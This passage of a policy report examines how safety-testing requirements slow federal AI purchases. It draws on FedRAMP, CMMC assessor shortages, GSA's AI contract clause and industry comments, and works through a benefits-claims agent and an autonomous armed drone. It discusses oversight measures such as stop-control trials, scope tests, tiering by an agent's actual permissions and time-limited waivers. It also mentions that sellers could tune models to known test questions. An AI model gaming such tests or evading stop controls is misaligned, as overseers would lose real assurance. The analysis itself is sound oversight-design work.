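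The seller then has to prepare its evidence. Under the traditional FedRAMP process, a cloud company assembled a package of hundreds or thousands of pages, hired an outside assessor and found an agency to sponsor it, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) collected cost estimates from six agencies and 13 cloud providers, which ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The range is wide partly because the agencies and providers counted costs in different ways, and few had records of what they had spent, so GAO's findings don't establish the top of the range as the price of authorization.

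FedRAMP has a better measurement of the wait for a reviewer. Its director, Pete Waterman, said that the average final review fell from a year to under 30 days by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). More than a hundred services had been waiting for review. The program had over 80 staff at the end of 2024, but fewer than 20 worked on assessments. It moved nearly everyone to assessments and cleared the backlog in six months. The review time is the program's own figure and excludes the time sellers spend preparing. Still, it suggests that an agency can sometimes remove most of a delay without weakening the requirement.

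The length of negotiations with model suppliers is harder to predict. GSA's March draft would have given companies in its catalog 60 days to accept the new clause. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) argued that this was too short for a company to list every AI system it used, check each supplier's terms for conflicts and find out whether the supplier would change them. This was a lawyer's forecast about a draft that GSA later replaced, but the problem is plausible because small sellers have little bargaining power with model makers.

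Updating the benefits agent means repeating its stop and scope tests. This delays the new version but doesn't delay the service, as long as the old version keeps running.

The delay would be much longer if every small change required a full retest. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, raised a similar problem about reporting changes to the government. GSA's June draft defined a material change to include "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. ACT pointed out that people and automated tools may change parts of a modern software system many times a day. A contract that sorts changes by what they affect avoids most of this retesting and reporting.

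### What CMMC cost small defense firms

CMMC is an example of a department requiring outside assessments before enough assessors exist. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the program had authorized 92 private assessment organizations for about 80,000 contractors that needed Level 2 certification. If all of them needed a private assessment every three years, each organization would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day.

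The number of assessors had risen only to 103 by May. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quoted an IT executive's estimate that about 1% of the companies that needed Level 2 certification had it. This is an industry claim, and the executive put the number of companies needing certification at 100,000 rather than 80,000.

In 2021, the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). At a House hearing on November 18, 2026, the head of SmartCert, a five-person company, said he had received a quote of just under $200,000 (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). His figure is higher partly because it also covered preparation and repairs. It is only one quote, from a witness asking for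 relief, but almost any small firm would struggle to pay about $40,000 per employee.

Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense supply base, so their departure could seriously reduce competition. GAO identified this risk, according to *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* (Gotthelf, 2026), but that does not show how many firms have left.

On July 13, the department suspended the phase that would have generally required private certificates for relevant new contracts from November 10. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns about the burden on small contractors. A September 3 memo instructed contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments. Companies must still assess themselves and meet the underlying security rules.

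The suspension doesn't seem to have stopped most companies from working toward certification. In a summer survey by Redspin, about 78% of respondents were still pursuing certification or already had it, while about 22% had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin performs these assessments, so it has an interest in showing continued demand. Prime contractors may also keep demanding certificates from their suppliers, since only 23% of those surveyed said they were relaxing the requirement.

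AI safety tests could burden small firms in much the same way, because the cost of a test depends little on the size of the contract. If a laboratory writes 1,650 scenarios for the benefits agent at 15 minutes each, checks 3,300 task logs at 15 an hour and runs the stop trials, the work would take about 680 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at $150 an hour. That cost would be 1% of a $10 million contract and half of a $200,000 one.

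The defense guidance on "unbiased" AI has raised a similar concern. On November 13, Lyskawa (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 that the guidance's broad language could lead officials to apply it unevenly and deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. The guidance was less than a month old, so this was a prediction, but a reasonable one. A large contractor can pay lawyers to work out what each official wants, while a startup may decide to sell to other customers.

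### What industry told GSA

The comments on GSA's June draft were also mostly predictions. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. ACT expected companies to raise their prices to cover the risk that the government would end a contract over a test they had never seen. The Professional Services Council, whose members sell services to the government, welcomed several of GSA's earlier revisions but wanted a phased start and less work for small businesses, according to its summary (PSC, 2026).

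GSA met some of these objections in the September clause:

| Objection to the June draft | Raised by | Result in September |
|---|---|---|
| It could cover almost any product in which an LLM processes government data | Coalition, ACT, PSC | Mostly met by the "material feature" test |
| It could cover a seller's own office tools | Coalition | Met, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
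| Sellers can't prove that a model's training data is free of ideological choices | ACT | Mostly met by a duty to make reasonable efforts |
| The government can keep its tests secret and set no fixed time for repairs | ACT | Apparently not met |
| Sellers can't compel model suppliers to cooperate | Coalition, ACT | Partly met, since fewer suppliers are covered, but the seller remains responsible |
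| Developers of open-weight models can't take on the clause's duties | PSC, ACT | Partly met, since duties now reach only subcontractors that handle government data |
| The clause overrides ordinary commercial terms | Coalition, ACT | Not met |
| Sellers need a phased start | PSC | Mostly not met, since the clause took effect in three weeks |

ACT found that the June draft's exemption for an LLM "embedded in a common commercial product" might have covered a popular chatbot but not a specialized medical model from a small company. The September test depends on what the government is buying rather than how common the product is, which should prevent that result.

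According to FedScoop, contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to the makers of fully open models, who publish the code and data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only published weights, so a small company that builds on one may still have to investigate a developer it has never dealt with.

Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quoted an analyst at CDT who called the final text a significant improvement. Ross Nodurft, whose trade group represents technology companies, said several parts of it could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

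Most of these objections concern the clause's main subjects, which are data, ownership, neutrality and supply chains, so they are poor evidence that requiring a test of an agent's stop control would slow a purchase. ACT's complaint about secret tests is the most relevant. A company can't prepare for a standard it doesn't know, but it can tune its model to the exact questions if it knows them. The agency can publish the property being tested, the passing score and the number of trials, and keep only the test claims secret.

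### The argument that clear requirements save time

Leaving safety out of a contract doesn't always make the purchase faster. Agency officials in GAO's study said they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own and that vetted contract terms would help. GSA reused terms from earlier AI purchases for its USAi platform. If a good requirement for stopping an AI system already existed, a benefits agency could copy it and spend its time deciding how many seconds the system should have to stop.

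Unclear rules have raised costs in CMMC. Witnesses at the November hearing said the military marks sensitive information inconsistently, so companies sometimes secure a whole set of files and the systems that handle them when only a small part needs protection. SmartCert's co-founder wanted the department to "aim the bar at the information that matters", but did not ask for weaker security. He said the department's own reform task force had also concluded that marking should be clearer.

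Unsettled terms can also stop a program already under way. The Defense Department had used Claude for about two years before the dispute over lawful uses led it to switch to other models. Negotiating permitted uses in 2024 might have taken months, but an agreement could have saved both sides a lot of trouble. If the negotiations had failed, the department would have known to buy elsewhere.

There is less evidence that safety failures themselves halt federal AI programs. GAO reported that FEMA had retired two of the AI tools in its study by February 2026, but it didn't attribute either decision to a safety problem. VA dropped a tool for detecting suicide risk in survey responses before putting it into production, because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. That case supports testing early to avoid waste, but it provides little evidence about safety.

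Reusable evidence can speed up later purchases. FedRAMP was founded on the idea that a company proves its security once and many agencies rely on the result. The number of authorizations at 24 large agencies grew by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. But nine agencies told GAO they were also using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization. Some offices will bypass a required check that is slow or inconvenient, and the government then gets neither the speed nor the assurance it wanted.

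Some recent rollouts were fast even with checks in place. FedRAMP's redesigned process, called 20x, lets companies apply without an agency sponsor. Companies in its pilot got authorization in under two months, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026), and the program set the same goal for some AI services. But the pilots were small and unusually well supported. The first three companies in the second round had all succeeded in the first, and each got five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before applying. FedTech's enthusiasm should also be discounted somewhat because its publisher, CDW, sells technology to agencies.

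USAi and the Defense Department's GenAI.mil each serve employees across many offices, which is much faster than having each office buy its own tools. But they are also limited evidence, because they mainly offer chatbots, not agents that change records. Any framework for deploying new AI models rapidly should account for this difference, for example by letting staff draft with a new model within days but requiring tests before the same model controls an agent.

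Safety requirements are only one of the things that slow adoption. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software because the license would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, which would have been unaffordable even without any safety tests.

Advocates of testing sometimes forget that delay also causes harm. If the benefits agent could clear a backlog of unpaid claims, each month of delay would leave people without money they are owed. A good requirement has to prevent more harm than its delay causes, which a test can't do if no one would act on the results.

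### Ways to shorten the wait

An agency can reduce delay in several ways, but each gives up some assurance:

| Design | What gets faster | Assurance given up |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers by consequence | Low-risk purchases skip most tests | Nobody measures error rates in the lowest tier |
| Reuse across agencies | Later buyers repeat fewer tests | Faults in a later buyer's own setup are easier to miss |
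| Limited trial | Useful work starts before all the evidence is in | Real people may suffer errors, and rare failures may not appear |
| Government-funded testing | Small firms don't have to pay for a laboratory | Sellers have less reason to find faults themselves |
| Time-limited waiver | Use starts at once | The agency lacks the missing evidence until the waiver ends |

Tiered requirements probably save the most time for the least loss of safety, if officials sort systems by how much harm an error could cause. FedRAMP already sorts cloud services this way. It is replacing its low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D, under rules that become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026 consolidated rules* (2026). An office in a hurry might describe its agent as a drafting tool to get a lower tier. To prevent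 this, the tier could depend on the system's actual permissions, which an engineer can check, and change automatically when someone adds a permission.

Reuse works best for evidence about the parts of a system that stay the same. If a second agency bought the benefits agent for its own records, it could accept the first agency's 299 stop trials and run 59 of its own, which would take about ten hours instead of 50. If all 59 succeeded, it could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20 or higher with 95% confidence.

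The second agency would be less likely to find faults specific to its own network. If the network made 3% of stops fail, the agent would have a 17% chance of passing the 59 trials, compared with about 1 in 9,000 for the full test. The shorter test may still be acceptable for an agent that changes addresses, particularly if the agency can also disable the agent's account.

Agencies also have to trust each other's evidence. In May 2026, most agencies had not yet reviewed a package from FedRAMP's new process, and many weren't sure what to do with one, according to FedTech. Legal 500 notes that GSA's clause lets sellers use existing FedRAMP, audit or certification materials to show that they vetted their subcontractors. That saves paperwork, but a FedRAMP certificate covers only security.

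Automation can help with some of this. FedRAMP 20x aims to check more than 80% of its requirements automatically, using data from the running service instead of long written descriptions. An agency could similarly receive the benefits agent's access settings and stop times every day. A program can check whether the agent has access to bank records more easily than it can judge whether a letter gave a claimant bad advice.

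A limited trial, such as the stage in which caseworkers approve every change, gives claimants some benefit while the agency collects evidence. The trial might still miss problems that appear only at full volume or in a busy month. It would also need a fixed end date and a decision about what happens next, since pilots tend to become permanent without anyone's approval.

Government-funded testing would remove much of the disadvantage for small companies. The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure, already has a contract for test and evaluation services. A shared laboratory would also find the same faults in several products and could warn other agencies. But with too few testers, it would create a queue like the one FedRAMP had before 2025. The government could reduce that risk by paying for a fixed number of hours at any approved laboratory. The seller should still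 run its own tests first.

Waivers are the quickest option and the easiest to abuse. Defense officials told GAO that they could waive CMMC requirements if outside problems became serious. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't fix those problems and that overusing them could undermine the program. A safer waiver would cover one version of one system and last 60 workdays. If the system hadn't passed the missing tests by then, it would lose access to the agency's records.

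It should also limit how many tasks the agent handles. If an untested agent acted out of scope in 1 task in 200, it would do so in about 600 tasks over 60 days at the full volume of 2,000 a day, compared with about 30 at 100 a day.

### Three purchases

The amount of delay worth accepting depends mostly on what the system can do before a person steps in. The times below are rough estimates for the work after delivery and assume the tests go well.

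| | Drafting assistant | Benefits-claims agent | Armed drone that selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely error | An official sends a misleading letter | Claimants miss payments | The drone kills civilians or friendly troops |
| Evidence before use | Data protections, model documentation, a signed list of tests | Scope and stop tests, planted errors, safety case | Realistic testing, independent evaluation, senior review |
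| Evidence it can reuse | Nearly all of it | Tests of the model and the stop control | Tests of unchanged parts |
| First use | Twenty employees for two weeks | Caseworkers approve every change | Test range, without live targets |
| Waiver | Reasonable for most tests | Short and at low volume | Only for urgent military need |
| Time to full use | Two to three weeks | About seven weeks | Many months, possibly years |

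For the drafting assistant, the agency can rely mostly on the seller's documents because an official reads each letter before it goes out. The drawbacks are that the agency won't have a measured error rate and some officials will approve letters they have barely read. A two-week trial should at least show whether the tool invents rules or gets deadlines wrong. If the agency later decides to let the assistant send letters by itself, the assistant should move up a tier first.

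The **benefits agent** needs real tests, but much of the testing schedule can overlap with useful work. The agent could begin staged use after about two weeks of formal testing. The 3,000 tasks that caseworkers approve would take a week and a half at 400 a day, and the 30,000 tasks with an overnight delay would take another three weeks. Officials could review the safety case while engineers connect the agent to the agency's records. Skipping the formal tests would save about two weeks on a purchase that may already have taken two years.

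A small seller should be able to get government money for the laboratory work, and a second agency could reuse part of the results. A waiver might be justified if a disaster doubled the number of claims. It could cover the longer scope test, but not the ban on access to bank details or the basic stop trials, since those trials take little time and can prevent serious damage.

A long wait is usually worth accepting for the armed drone because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike. Simulation and test ranges can provide evidence, but the military can't run a limited trial on real targets as freely as a benefits office can try an agent on a hundred claims. The military can also reuse less of its existing evidence. Most of the evidence for a navigation system that has flown for years may still apply, but a new targeting model needs its own.

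An urgent need may justify fielding even a weapon before testing is complete. If enemy forces are attacking troops every night, delivering a drone a year late may lead to more deaths than leaving some tests unfinished. Directive 3000.09 allows a waiver of the senior review in such cases. A careful waiver would limit the drone to one area and one type of target, set an end date, and still require tests showing that the drone stays inside that area and breaks off an attack on command.
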